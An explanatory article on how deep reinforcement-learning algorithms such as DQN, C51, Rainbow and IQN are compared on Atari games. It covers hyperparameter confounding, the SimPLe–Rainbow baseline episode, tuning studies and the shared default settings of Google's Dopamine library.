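# Standardised protocols for comparing deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, with the Dopamine framework as a case study

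## How game-playing agents learn and how they are scored

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network with several layers to estimate which actions those are. A protocol for comparing deep reinforcement-learning algorithms is everything that experimenters keep the same for each algorithm: the settings, the rules of the test environment, the length of training, the number of runs and the method of scoring. An agent's final score depends on both the algorithm and the protocol, so a higher score can come from either.

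Much of the evidence comes from old Atari video games and from agents descended from DQN (deep Q-network). DeepMind published the best-known form of DQN in 2015, after a first version in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The 2015 agent received only the pixels and the score. It learned 49 games using the same algorithm, network design and settings, and its overall level was comparable to that of a professional human games tester. Stronger agents have long since overtaken it, but it remains the standard introduction to the subject. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still gives it a chapter of its own.

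### Atari games as a test

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes software that lets a learning agent play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The software, known as ALE, is built on Stella, an open-source emulator of the console. It passes the screen image to the agent, takes back one of 18 joystick actions, and calculates the reward, usually the change in the game's score since the previous screen. An episode begins with a reset and ends when the game ends.

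The games were attractive because they differ considerably, so an agent that does well on most of them has some claim to generality. They were also designed by people with no stake in the research, so they were not built to favour a particular method. By 2017, hundreds of papers had used the ALE, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017).

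One screen of the game is a frame, and the console produces 60 frames per second. Agents usually choose an action and hold it for several frames, a practice known as frame skipping, which makes the problem easier and the experiment faster. Bellemare and colleagues held each action for five frames. DQN held it for four, which became the usual number. One decision and the frames it covers make up an agent step. At four frames per step, an agent makes 15 decisions per second of play, and 200 million frames are 50 million agent steps. Papers use both units, and confusing them produces a fourfold error.

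The software also processes the raw frames before the agent sees them. The console drew some objects only on every other frame, so the software merges two successive frames into one image. A single image cannot show which way a ball is moving, so the software gives the agent a stack of the four most recent images. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) varied the frame skip and the number of stacked images for DQN on five games, with five runs per setting, and found that both could change performance a great deal.

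(The console is also fully deterministic: the same actions always produce the same game. An agent could in principle memorise a winning sequence, which is why later versions of the ALE offer sticky actions, a rule that sometimes repeats the previous action whatever the agent chose.)

### What the agent estimates

An agent that cared only about the next reward would play badly, since in most games the useful move comes well before the points. So the agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

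return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps later than another counts about 37% as much.

The value function Q(s, a) is the average return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on with its usual way of playing. If the agent had the correct Q for the best possible way of playing, it could play that way by taking the action with the highest value in each situation. The agent is not given this Q and has to learn it.

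Q-learning, a method from 1989, builds it from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and lands in situation s′. It now has one piece of real information, the reward, plus its own opinion of the new situation. Together they make the Q-learning target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The agent then moves its old estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target. Say the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 6, and γ is 0.99. The target is 1 + 5.94 = 6.94, the old estimate was 1.94 too low, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new estimate is 5.194.

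Most of the target is itself an estimate. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) use a phrase from the field's standard textbook to describe this, saying that the agent must "learn a guess from a guess". A table that stores one value for every pair of situation and action is enough when there are few situations, but an Atari game has far too many. The console's working memory is only 1,024 bits, yet it can take about 10³⁰⁸ different configurations. DQN replaces the table with a neural network that reads the stack of images and outputs one value per action, so that experience with one screen also changes the estimates for similar screens.

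### One pass through the DQN loop

Training repeats a short cycle millions of times.

1. **Act.** The network computes a value for every action in the current situation. With probability epsilon the agent ignores these values and acts at random; otherwise it takes the action with the highest value. This is epsilon-greedy exploration. DQN starts with epsilon at 1, which is purely random play, and lowers it to 0.1 over the first 4 million frames.
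2. **Store.** The agent writes what just happened, the transition (s, a, r, s′), into the replay memory. The memory holds the last million transitions, and the oldest drop out as new ones arrive.
3. **Sample.** After every fourth agent step, the program draws a small batch of transitions from the memory, each with the same chance of selection. Most of them happened long before the current moment of play.
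4. **Update.** For every transition in the batch, the program compares the network's estimate with the target and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap.
5. **Refresh.** At regular intervals the program copies the weights into a second network, the target network, which stays frozen until the next copy.

The fourth step minimises a squared error, the DQN loss:

loss = ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

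Here θ denotes the weights of the network that is learning, and θ⁻ the older weights in the target network. Only θ changes during an update. When an episode ends, there is no s′ whose value must be estimated, so the target is the reward alone. Treating each lost life as the end of an episode therefore changes the targets. DQN also clips rewards, keeping only their sign, so that the same learning rate can be used for games whose rewards are single points and games whose rewards are in the thousands. Castro notes the drawback that the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

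A run of 200 million frames repeats steps 3 and 4 roughly 12.5 million times. At any moment, the replay memory covers a fiftieth of the run, or about 18 hours of play at the console's own speed. Updates start only after the first 200,000 frames, so that the memory already has some variety.

The agent stores old transitions and learns from random samples of them because consecutive screens are nearly identical, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that learning from such strongly correlated samples is inefficient. Learning from each transition as it happens can also make learning oscillate or diverge, because the agent's current estimates determine where it goes next and therefore what it learns from. Random sampling from a large memory counters this by averaging over many past ways of playing. Q-learning suits this arrangement because it can learn from actions that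 the current agent would no longer take. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN's performance deteriorated severely when its developers switched the replay memory off.

The target network addresses a related problem. The same weights produce the estimates for s and s′, and the two screens look alike, so raising one estimate tends to raise the other. Because the target depends on the estimate for s′, it tends to rise as the estimate for s is raised towards it. Using a frozen copy of the network to compute the target keeps it fixed for a while. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) credits both the frozen copy and the memory with dramatic improvements.

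### C51, Rainbow, IQN and PPO

Researchers published many modifications of DQN between 2015 and 2018. Three of them, along with one agent from a different family, come up repeatedly in arguments about protocols.

C51 predicts a distribution of returns, whereas DQN predicts their average. Gendron-Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning*, explain why with a commuter whose train takes 15 minutes on four days out of five and 30 minutes on the fifth. The average is 18 minutes, but no single journey takes 18 minutes. C51 assigns a probability to each of 51 evenly spaced possible returns. To learn, it takes the distribution predicted for the next situation, multiplies the returns by γ, adds the reward and fits the result back onto the same 51 values. Like DQN, it picks the action with the highest average return.

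*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) adds six existing ideas to DQN, one of which is C51's distribution. Double Q-learning reduces overestimates by using one network to choose the next action and another to value it. Prioritised replay draws transitions with large errors more often. A dueling network estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. Multi-step learning sums several real rewards before adding the agent's own estimate of later ones. The number of rewards summed is called the update horizon, or n, and Rainbow uses three. Noisy layers replace epsilon-greedy exploration with learned randomness inside the network.

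*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced implicit quantile networks (IQN), which remove C51's fixed list of returns. The network receives a fraction between 0 and 1 along with the images, and is trained to output the matching quantile of the return. For 0.9, this is the value that the return stays below nine times out of ten. To choose an action, the agent averages the outputs over randomly drawn fractions. In 2018, IQN nearly matched Rainbow without Rainbow's other additions.

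Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing actions by comparing Q-values. It discourages any single update from changing those probabilities too much.

### From game points to comparable numbers

An agent's score in a game is the sum of the rewards in an episode, without discounting or clipping. This differs from the quantity that DQN learns to maximise. Castro thinks the mismatch may be desirable as a kind of test condition, but that it deserves more attention. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can raise its score by collecting small rewards in an endless loop while ignoring what a human player would regard as the point of the game.

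Raw scores also do not travel between games. A thousand points may be superb in one and trivial in another. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

On a human-normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human scores 1, or 0% and 100%. The result depends heavily on who the human is. In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues published scores for a random player and for a beginner who had never used an Atari 2600. In *H.E.R.O.* the random player scored 712, the beginner 6,087 and the best learning agent 6,459, so the agent's normalised score is 1.07. In *Seaquest* the three scores were 108, 156 and 665, which gives the agent 11.6, mostly because the beginner barely beat random play. In *Boxing* the beginner scored −2 and the random player −1, so the scale is reversed and a better agent gets a lower normalised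 score. The DQN team used a professional games tester, who is a more sensible reference, but the scale still depends on a single human benchmark for each game.

To compare agents across the whole collection, researchers have to reduce dozens of these numbers to one. Hessel and colleagues reported the median over 57 games. They distrusted the mean because a few games dominate it. In *Atlantis*, for example, agents outscore humans by orders of magnitude.

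A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how much training the agent had. Two training lengths are common. DQN established the older one, 200 million frames per game, which is nearly 39 days of continuous play. The other is Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with 100,000 agent steps of training on each, equal to 400,000 frames or just under two hours of play. It was introduced in 2019 with the SimPLe agent to reward agents that learn from little experience. According to Castro, even this small amount of training was enough for superhuman performance by 2023.

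The names of the two run lengths are easy to misread because "200 million" counts frames and "100k" counts agent steps. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) calls the nomenclature "frustratingly confusing". The longer run contains 500 times as much experience as the shorter one, although dividing 200 million by 100,000 gives 2,000.

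### What the name "DQN" covers

When a paper reports that a new agent beats DQN, the name may refer to any of four things.

It may mean the algorithm, which consists of the loss given above, the replay memory and the target network. Papers describe the algorithm mathematically but leave many numerical values unspecified.

Hyperparameters are the values that an experimenter chooses and the agent does not learn. They include the learning rate, how fast epsilon falls, how many transitions the memory holds and how often the target network refreshes. DQN's learning rate was 0.00025, and Rainbow's was a quarter of that. Castro argues that an algorithm's performance often depends more on such settings than on its mathematical properties. One of his examples is the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights. DQN improved significantly when he and Obando-Ceron replaced its original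 optimiser, RMSProp, with a newer one, Adam. Most people would still call the Adam version DQN, so a table of results that lists "DQN" may refer to either version.

The name "DQN" can also refer to a piece of code. Most researchers connect an agent to the ALE through a library such as Google's Dopamine, CleanRL, Stable-Baselines3 or Gymnasium, each with its own options and default values. Castro found that, by default, losing a life ends a training episode in two of these four libraries but not in the other two. Two people who run "DQN" from different libraries with default settings can therefore train their agents on slightly different games.

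Finally, the protocol around the agent covers the environment's rules, the training length, the number of runs and the scoring. Hyperparameters also become part of the protocol once an experimenter fixes them for a comparison, but it helps to treat them separately because papers tend to present them as part of the agent.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues retell an early case from Atari 100k in which these meanings differed. SimPLe outperformed Rainbow, then the state of the art, after 100,000 agent steps, but Rainbow's settings came from work on runs of 200 million frames. Another group then tuned the same Rainbow algorithm's hyperparameters for the short run, named the result Data-Efficient Rainbow, and outperformed SimPLe. The first comparison therefore showed that SimPLe beat Rainbow with its long-run settings, but could not establish whether it beat the Rainbow algorithm itself.

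## Why comparisons need common settings, and when common settings mislead

Experimenters can credit a difference in score to the algorithms only if they hold everything else equal, including the settings, the environment, the training budget and, as far as possible, the luck of the seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). If the settings also differ, experimenters cannot tell from the two scores how much of the difference the settings caused. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and it is the main argument for common settings.

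Seeds and budgets are harder to equalise than they look. Two algorithms given the same seed still choose different actions and soon face different screens, so experimenters run each algorithm several times and average the results. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) measure budgets in steps rather than episodes, because episodes can differ greatly in length. They imagine one agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring during its first episode and another that reaches the goal in 100. The explorer may play almost perfectly by its second episode, so a chart that counts episodes would make it look like the faster learner, although it has had about a hundred times as much experience.

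### An invented example

Suppose that algorithms A and B play the same game for the same length of time, and that each can run with settings S1 or S2. The scores are invented:

| | Settings S1 | Settings S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 100 | 140 |
| Algorithm B | 120 | 130 |

Now suppose that A's developers published it with S1, and that B's developers published theirs a year later with S2. The later paper lists 100 for A and 130 for B, a lead of 30 points. Replacing A with B under S1 adds 20 points, and then moving B to S2 adds another 10. If A moves to S2 first, it gains 40 points, and replacing it with B then loses 10. The algorithm's contribution to the lead is therefore 20 points when measured under S1 and −10 when measured under S2.

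This happens because S2 raises A's score by 40 points and B's by only 10. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. If S2 had added 10 points to both algorithms, B would have won by 20 under either setting, and the choice of setting would not have mattered. As it is, B wins under S1 and A wins under S2. A researcher who tests both algorithms under S1 removes the confounding and gets a fair result, but it holds only for S1.

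Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm with all its hyperparameters filled in a fully specified algorithm, and compare it to a subspecies, such as the common lab rat. An algorithm with some or all of its hyperparameters left open is an unspecified algorithm, which is more like the whole species. An experiment with common settings compares two fully specified algorithms, but the conclusions in papers tend to be about unspecified ones ("B outperforms A").

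Researchers can deal with the problem in three main ways. They can give both algorithms one shared setting, and in the example either B scores 20 points higher or A scores 10 points higher, depending on the setting. They can give both the same amount of tuning and compare the best results, in which case A scores 140 and B scores 130. Or they can report performance across many settings, for instance as an average, which is 120 for A and 125 for B. Each method treats A and B alike, so none is unfair in the ordinary sense, but they suit different users. The shared setting matters to someone who will run the software unchanged, the best result to someone with the resources to tune it, and the average to someone who has to guess the settings.

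### The objection to shared settings

The main objection to a shared setting is that it was usually developed for a particular algorithm. Obando-Ceron and colleagues observe that researchers typically either inherit hyperparameters from earlier methods or tune them for the method they are proposing. Suppose that S1 began as the settings for B, and that B's developers spent months adjusting them. A comparison under S1 then favours B and any close relative of B that works well with the same values. An algorithm that works differently may need a different learning rate or update horizon, and would then do badly under S1 for that reason alone.

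Using each algorithm's own published settings is no better, because those settings were chosen in different ways. The developers of a new method have good reason to tune it carefully and much less reason to tune the baseline. The choice of settings can also change rankings. When the developers of Google's Dopamine library gave four published agents nearly uniform settings, their order in *Seaquest* changed.

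Shared settings would do little harm if settings made little difference to scores, or if the settings that suited one algorithm also suited the others.

### SimPLe and Rainbow at 100,000 steps

The comparison between SimPLe and Rainbow on Atari 100k is the best-known case of a baseline with the wrong settings. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) describes SimPLe, which trains a neural network to predict a game's next frames and rewards, then trains a PPO agent inside this simulation. The agent returns to the real game to collect more data, which improves the simulation, and the cycle repeats 15 times. In total the agent takes 102,400 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the simulated one.

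Kaiser and colleagues used Rainbow from the Dopamine library for comparison and tuned it, though retellings often leave out the tuning. They tried update horizons of 1 and 3, learning updates after every step or every fourth step, and three starting points for learning, training five agents with each combination. From this search they chose a horizon of 3, an update every fourth step and a start after 20,000 steps, which are Rainbow's usual values from runs of 200 million frames.

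But the search used only one game, *Pong*, and ran for 1 million steps, ten times the length of the comparison. Rainbow scores −19.5 in *Pong* after 100,000 steps, hardly better than random play, and 20.6 after 1 million, where the maximum is 21. So the search probably favoured settings that master *Pong* eventually over settings that learn something in the first 100,000 steps.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt the result. If a learned simulation were perfect, and the agent only ever asked it about situations that had already occurred, it would return exactly the transitions in the replay memory. An imperfect simulation used in this way should therefore not be better than the memory. To test this, they adapted Rainbow to short runs:

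- It updates the network after every agent step instead of every fourth.
- Its update horizon is 20 instead of 3.
- It starts learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.
- It has a smaller network and a higher learning rate (0.0001 instead of 0.0000625).

Under its usual settings, Rainbow learns nothing during the first fifth of a 100,000-step run and then makes about 20,000 updates. The adapted version, Data-Efficient Rainbow, makes about 98,000. (Many later accounts give its update horizon as 10, which is the value that Obando-Ceron and colleagues use. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested both and found no statistically significant difference.)

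Update frequency mattered more than the horizon. Replaying more transitions was also not enough. When van Hasselt and colleagues kept updating every fourth step but made each batch four times as large, the agent replayed just as many transitions but scored significantly lower.

Data-Efficient Rainbow matched SimPLe's median human-normalised score after 70,000 steps and was roughly 25% ahead after 100,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues also ran Rainbow's usual settings in their own code, with poor results, so a difference in software does not explain the improvement. Some of the scores after 100,000 steps, from both papers:

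| Game | Rainbow, usual settings | SimPLe, first version | SimPLe, later version | Data-Efficient Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Road Runner* | 524 | 5,169 | 5,641 | 9,600 |
| *Frostbite* | 140 | 255 | 237 | 867 |
| *Freeway* | 0.1 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 27.9 |
| *Q\*bert* | 236 | 560 | 1,289 | 1,153 |
| *Breakout* | 3.3 | 12.7 | 16.4 | 1.9 |
| *Pong* | −19.5 | 5.2 | 12.8 | −19.3 |

The table includes two versions of SimPLe because its developers improved it too, mainly by training the simulation for five times as long. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared their agent with the first version and reported 17 wins in 26 games, although their list of scores shows 16. Kaiser and colleagues point out that against the later version, each agent wins 13. The later version of SimPLe beat Rainbow in 20 of the 26 games when Rainbow had not been retuned.

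After retuning, Rainbow went from clearly losing to SimPLe to roughly matching it. Castro writes that properly tuned Rainbow was "significantly stronger", which fits the first version of SimPLe but not the later one.

The episode also changed the explanation of SimPLe's success. Kaiser and colleagues had presented that success as evidence for learning a model of the game. But SimPLe also did far more learning per step of real play than Rainbow did with its usual settings, which confounded the comparison. Most of SimPLe's advantage disappeared once Rainbow did more learning per step. A learned model may still help in particular games, since SimPLe remained far ahead in *Pong* and *Breakout*.

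### Whether good settings carry over

The SimPLe episode shows that settings can matter a great deal, but it concerns one algorithm at one length of training. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested more generally whether the best value of a hyperparameter stays the best when something else changes. They studied Data-Efficient Rainbow and DrQ(ε), a version of DQN adapted to Atari 100k, on the 26 games of that benchmark. By their own count they varied 12 hyperparameters, although their list of tested values has 21 entries. They ran every setting with five seeds, both for 100,000 steps and for 40 million frames, which is 100 times as long, for a total of about 108,000 runs.

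To summarise the results, they devised a consistency score, which they call the Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score. For each game, agent or training length, they rank the values of a hyperparameter from best to worst. Values whose results overlap share an averaged rank, so that small random differences do not count as changes. The score is then

THC = average over all values of (highest rank − lowest rank) / (number of values − 1)

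A score of 0 means that the ranking is the same everywhere, and a high score means that the hyperparameter probably needs retuning. One of their illustrations has three values ranked in five games:

| | Ranks in the five games | Highest − lowest | Divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 1, 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Second value | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third value | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.0 |

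The average of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 is about 0.83. This score is high even though the first value is the best in three of five games, because the score measures the worst case, and coming last in a single game is enough to give that value the full range.

The best settings mostly agreed between the two agents. Every score was below 0.5, where lower means more consistent, and scores tended to be even lower for the short runs. At 40 million frames, the batch size and the update horizon were the least consistent hyperparameters. These results are fairly reassuring for comparing DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN under shared settings, since all four belong to the same family, but much less so for comparing one of them with PPO. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say that agreement was to be expected because both agents are built on Q-learning, and they tested no agent of another kind.

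The best settings mostly differed between the two training lengths. In short runs, updating after every step worked best and updating every sixth step worked poorly, while at 40 million frames the order was reversed. The best update horizon was around 10 in the short runs and as low as 1 in the long ones. Even the best value of the Adam optimiser's epsilon, a small constant that prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the epsilon used for exploration, was about a hundred times larger in the long runs. Settings that suit Rainbow at 200 million frames are therefore a poor guide to what suits it at 400,000, which is what went wrong in the comparison with SimPLe.

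Rankings of the settings agreed least between games. This is partly because there were 26 games to compare but only two agents, and adding rankings can widen the gap between a setting's highest and lowest rank but never narrow it. But the individual results are striking even without the agreement score. In the long runs, a batch of four transitions was the best choice for DrQ(ε) in *Asterix*, *Breakout*, *Gopher* and *Seaquest*, and the worst in nearly all the other games. In *Gopher*, changing Data-Efficient Rainbow's update horizon from 10 to 1 multiplied its score by about 28.

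These differences also cast doubt on the common practice of tuning an agent on three to five games and then testing it on all of them. The chosen games may favour one algorithm's settings over another's, and an average score over all the games would not show this. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single set of hyperparameters will perform well in every game. If so, DQN, which used one set for all 49 of its games, must have scored lower in some of them than it could have with other settings.

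### Equal tuning

If shared settings favour whichever algorithm they came from, an alternative is to tune every algorithm to the same extent. Patterson and colleagues recommend doing this in two stages. In the tuning stage, the experimenter chooses a set of values to try for each hyperparameter, runs every combination several times and picks the best combination for each algorithm. If the best value of a hyperparameter lies at the edge of its range, the range was probably too narrow, and the experimenter should widen it and continue. In the comparison stage, the experimenter compares the algorithms on new runs with the chosen settings.

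The second set of runs matters because chance usually inflates the best score in a large search. Suppose that 50 settings would all score 100 in the long run, and that their measured averages scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The highest measured average will then be about 122. An algorithm with more settings to try would have its best score inflated more, even if it were no better.

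The check for edges would have flagged the Rainbow search on *Pong*, because the chosen horizon, update period and starting point were each the largest value available. Widening the ranges would have led towards longer horizons, which help in short runs, but also towards even less frequent updates, which do not. Equal tuning therefore works only if the tuning runs resemble the final comparison in both length and choice of games.

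The largest body of evidence on how much tuning is enough comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026). Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 agents across ten algorithms and 114 datasets, with about 200 settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. They studied offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and does not explore or gather its own data during training. The exact numbers may therefore not apply to DQN and its relatives.

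Tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms. With settings based on the original papers, BCQ scored higher than IQL over the 49 datasets on which both could be compared, but after tuning, IQL scored higher.

For tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stopped tuning when the scores levelled off could therefore publish the wrong ranking. On the Atari datasets, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores continued to rise. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 settings as a compromise. They judged rankings from smaller parts of their search against the ranking from the full search. The two must match once the smaller part grows to include the whole search, so they may have underestimated how long rankings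 take to settle.

Omi and colleagues also compared the effect of settings with that of seeds. In 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about the same size. A paper with many seeds and one badly chosen setting can therefore report a very precise score from which readers learn little about the algorithm. Omi and colleagues want authors to report the range of values they searched, the method and budget of the search, and the rule for choosing the final values.

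Few groups have the computing time to tune every baseline separately, which is a good practical argument for shared settings. Obando-Ceron and colleagues needed one to two days on a graphics processor for each run of 40 million frames, a fifth of the standard training length. At that length, trying 25 settings once in each of 57 games would take 1,425 runs for a single algorithm, or roughly four to eight years on one processor.

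Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning trials may not make a comparison fair, because some algorithms have more hyperparameters than others. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 16 in DQN and 25 in Rainbow. With five possible values for each, DQN has about 150 billion combinations and Rainbow about 300 quadrillion, so the same number of trials covers a far smaller share of Rainbow's. This seems unfair to Rainbow if the aim is to find out what the algorithm can do at its best, but fair if the aim is to advise users, who would face the same difficulty in tuning it.

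A compromise that takes less computation is to choose better shared settings. Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of the settings from each of a group of environments and used the median value of each hyperparameter as the algorithm's new default. They then tested these defaults in 25 environments not used to choose them. On a scale where random play is 0 and the behaviour in the dataset is 1, the average of the middle half of the scores rose from 0.47 with a standard library's defaults to 0.70 with the new ones. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the new defaults gave about half the benefit of tuning without any tuning for the new environment. Each algorithm had its own defaults, which avoids the objection that one algorithm is run with settings chosen for another.

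### Reporting performance across many settings

The remaining approach is to report how an algorithm's performance depends on its settings. One proposal, which Adkins and colleagues credit to Jordan and others in 2020, is to draw settings at random and report how likely the algorithm is to do well. Adkins and colleagues object that nobody tunes an algorithm this way. The reported likelihood also depends on the range from which the settings are drawn, so an experimenter can make almost any algorithm look bad by including unreasonable learning rates.

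Adkins and colleagues propose to measure how much an algorithm gains from separate tuning for each task. They first rescale the scores on each task, so that 0 is the 5th percentile of everything they observed there and 1 is the 95th. Then

sensitivity = average score with the best setting for each task − average score with the best single setting for all tasks

Take an invented algorithm with two settings and two tasks:

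| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Setting 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

When tuned separately for each task, the algorithm uses setting 1 for task 1 and setting 2 for task 2, and averages 0.85. The best single setting averages 0.70. The difference, 0.15, is the algorithm's sensitivity, the part of the tuned score that depends on tuning for each task.

They applied this to PPO and six variants that normalise some quantity inside the algorithm, such as the inputs or the advantage (an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour). Many researchers expected normalisation to make PPO easier to tune. The experiment used five simulated bodies that learn to move, including a cheetah and an ant. Four hyperparameters with five values each gave 625 settings. They ran each combination of variant, task and setting 200 times, for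 a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of normalising the advantage raised the tuned score, but also the sensitivity. For two of them, which scale the advantage by the spread of recent returns, the sensitivity rose by more than the score did. Subtracting the sensitivity from the tuned score shows that these two scored lower than plain PPO when one setting had to serve for all five tasks, although they beat it when the experimenter tuned for each task. This is the same kind of reversal as in the invented example of A and B, but with real algorithms and many runs.

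Adkins and colleagues add a second measure, the smallest number of hyperparameters that an experimenter must tune for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Tuning the fourth hyperparameter added little for some variants but continued to improve others. The relative ranking of plain PPO and one of the scaled variants depended on the number of hyperparameters tuned.

The sensitivity measure uses only the best scores, so an algorithm that fails under almost every setting can still count as insensitive if one setting works on every task. The measure also depends on the choice of tasks, and Adkins and colleagues concede that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy ones. Their own five tasks are quite similar to each other, although dropping any one of them left the overall results mostly unchanged. However, anyone who has already tuned an algorithm on several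 tasks with the same grid of settings can compute the measure from those scores without running more experiments.

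## How Dopamine fixes the settings, and a ranking that changed

Dopamine, a Python library for training agents to play Atari games, takes the shared-settings approach. Its developers tested how moving agents from their published settings to shared ones affects their ranking. A team at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, released the library in August 2018 and named it after the brain chemical involved in reward-motivated behaviour.

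The Dopamine team wanted code that researchers could change quickly. Castro and Bellemare (2018), in *Introducing a New Framework for Flexible and Reproducible Reinforcement Learning Research*, complained that most existing frameworks were not both flexible and stable, and that reproducing results with them often took too long. Castro (2018), in a talk titled *Dopamine*, described wanting an existing program to count its learning updates and occasionally print the total. The solution he was given required several linked TensorFlow commands in exactly the right order. The team decided to write a simpler framework.

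Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) argue in *Dopamine*, the paper that describes the library, that different kinds of research need different software. They built Dopamine mainly for testing changes to learning algorithms and for teaching. In their view, studies that compare many existing agents usually need a larger and more complicated framework, because it has to fit many methods into one structure. Ranking published agents was therefore a secondary use of Dopamine.

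### Four agents in about 2,000 lines

The version described in the paper has 12 files and a little over 2,000 lines of code. (The file count is 14 in Castro's slides and about 15 in the launch post.) It includes four agents: DQN, C51, a reduced form of Rainbow, and IQN. The Runner component passes screens from the game to the agent and the agent's actions back to the game. Other components record the scores and save the state of the experiment so that a run can resume after a crash.

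The four agents share most of their code. The Rainbow program extends the DQN program, C51 is the Rainbow program with different settings, and IQN extends the Rainbow program. All four therefore process images the same way and store transitions in the same kind of memory, which removes many accidental differences that four separately written programs would have.

A new agent can inherit this code too. One example in the paper replaces a single short function to turn DQN into an agent that acts at random. Everything else, including DQN's default values, stays the same. If a researcher adds a real idea in this way and the new agent beats DQN, the improvement comes from the idea or from luck. Common settings work best for this kind of comparison. Comparing four published agents is harder because each already has its own settings.

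Automated tests run more than 98% of Dopamine's code. They catch many mistakes, but a line can run without an error and still calculate the wrong thing. According to Dopamine's list of changes, Google fixed a subtle bug in IQN seven weeks after the release and updated all the downloadable results. The IQN curve in the launch post's plot of the four agents in *Seaquest* therefore came from the code with the bug. The paper followed in December, after the fix.

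### One configuration file per experiment

Dopamine collects the settings of an experiment in one text file, using a tool called gin-config. For example, the line `DQNAgent.epsilon_train = 0.01` sets the final value of epsilon during training. To turn off sticky actions, the experimenter changes one line to `Runner.sticky_actions = False` without editing the program. Each agent comes with a file for Dopamine's default settings and at least one for published settings, so a reader can compare them line by line.

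All of these files share some values, including the usual 200 million frames of training, the replay memory size, a batch of 32 transitions and a discount factor of 0.99. The four agents all descend from DQN and had inherited these values before Dopamine existed.

Parts of the protocol are set in the program code rather than the configuration file, so a reader who compares only configuration files will miss them. *Atari of Dopamine*, written in 2024 by the GitHub user theovincent, lists what a programmer must copy to reproduce the library's Atari experiments elsewhere. The list includes three such settings: the method for shrinking the image, the three blank images that fill the stack at the start of an episode, and the distribution of the network's initial weights, which differs between DQN and IQN.

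### Default and published settings

The default settings combine two earlier sets of choices. The values for the agent come from Rainbow, and most of the rules for the environment come from the recommendations of Machado and colleagues. (Dopamine departs from those recommendations by offering the agent only the joystick actions that have an effect in the game.) Castro and colleagues summarise the differences from the published settings as follows, with all periods in frames:

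| Setting | Dopamine default | DQN | C51 | Rainbow | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions (the game sometimes repeats the previous action) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| What ends a training episode | Game over | Life lost | Life lost | Life lost | Life lost |
| Training epsilon (final chance of a random action while learning) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Evaluation epsilon (the same chance in test games, with learning switched off) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
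| Epsilon decay (how long epsilon takes to fall from 1) | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| Minimum history (experience collected before learning starts) | 80,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Target-network period (time between refreshes) | 32,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |

In the rows below the two environment rules, the default column is identical to the Rainbow column. One could therefore object that the shared settings favour Rainbow, the algorithm they came from.

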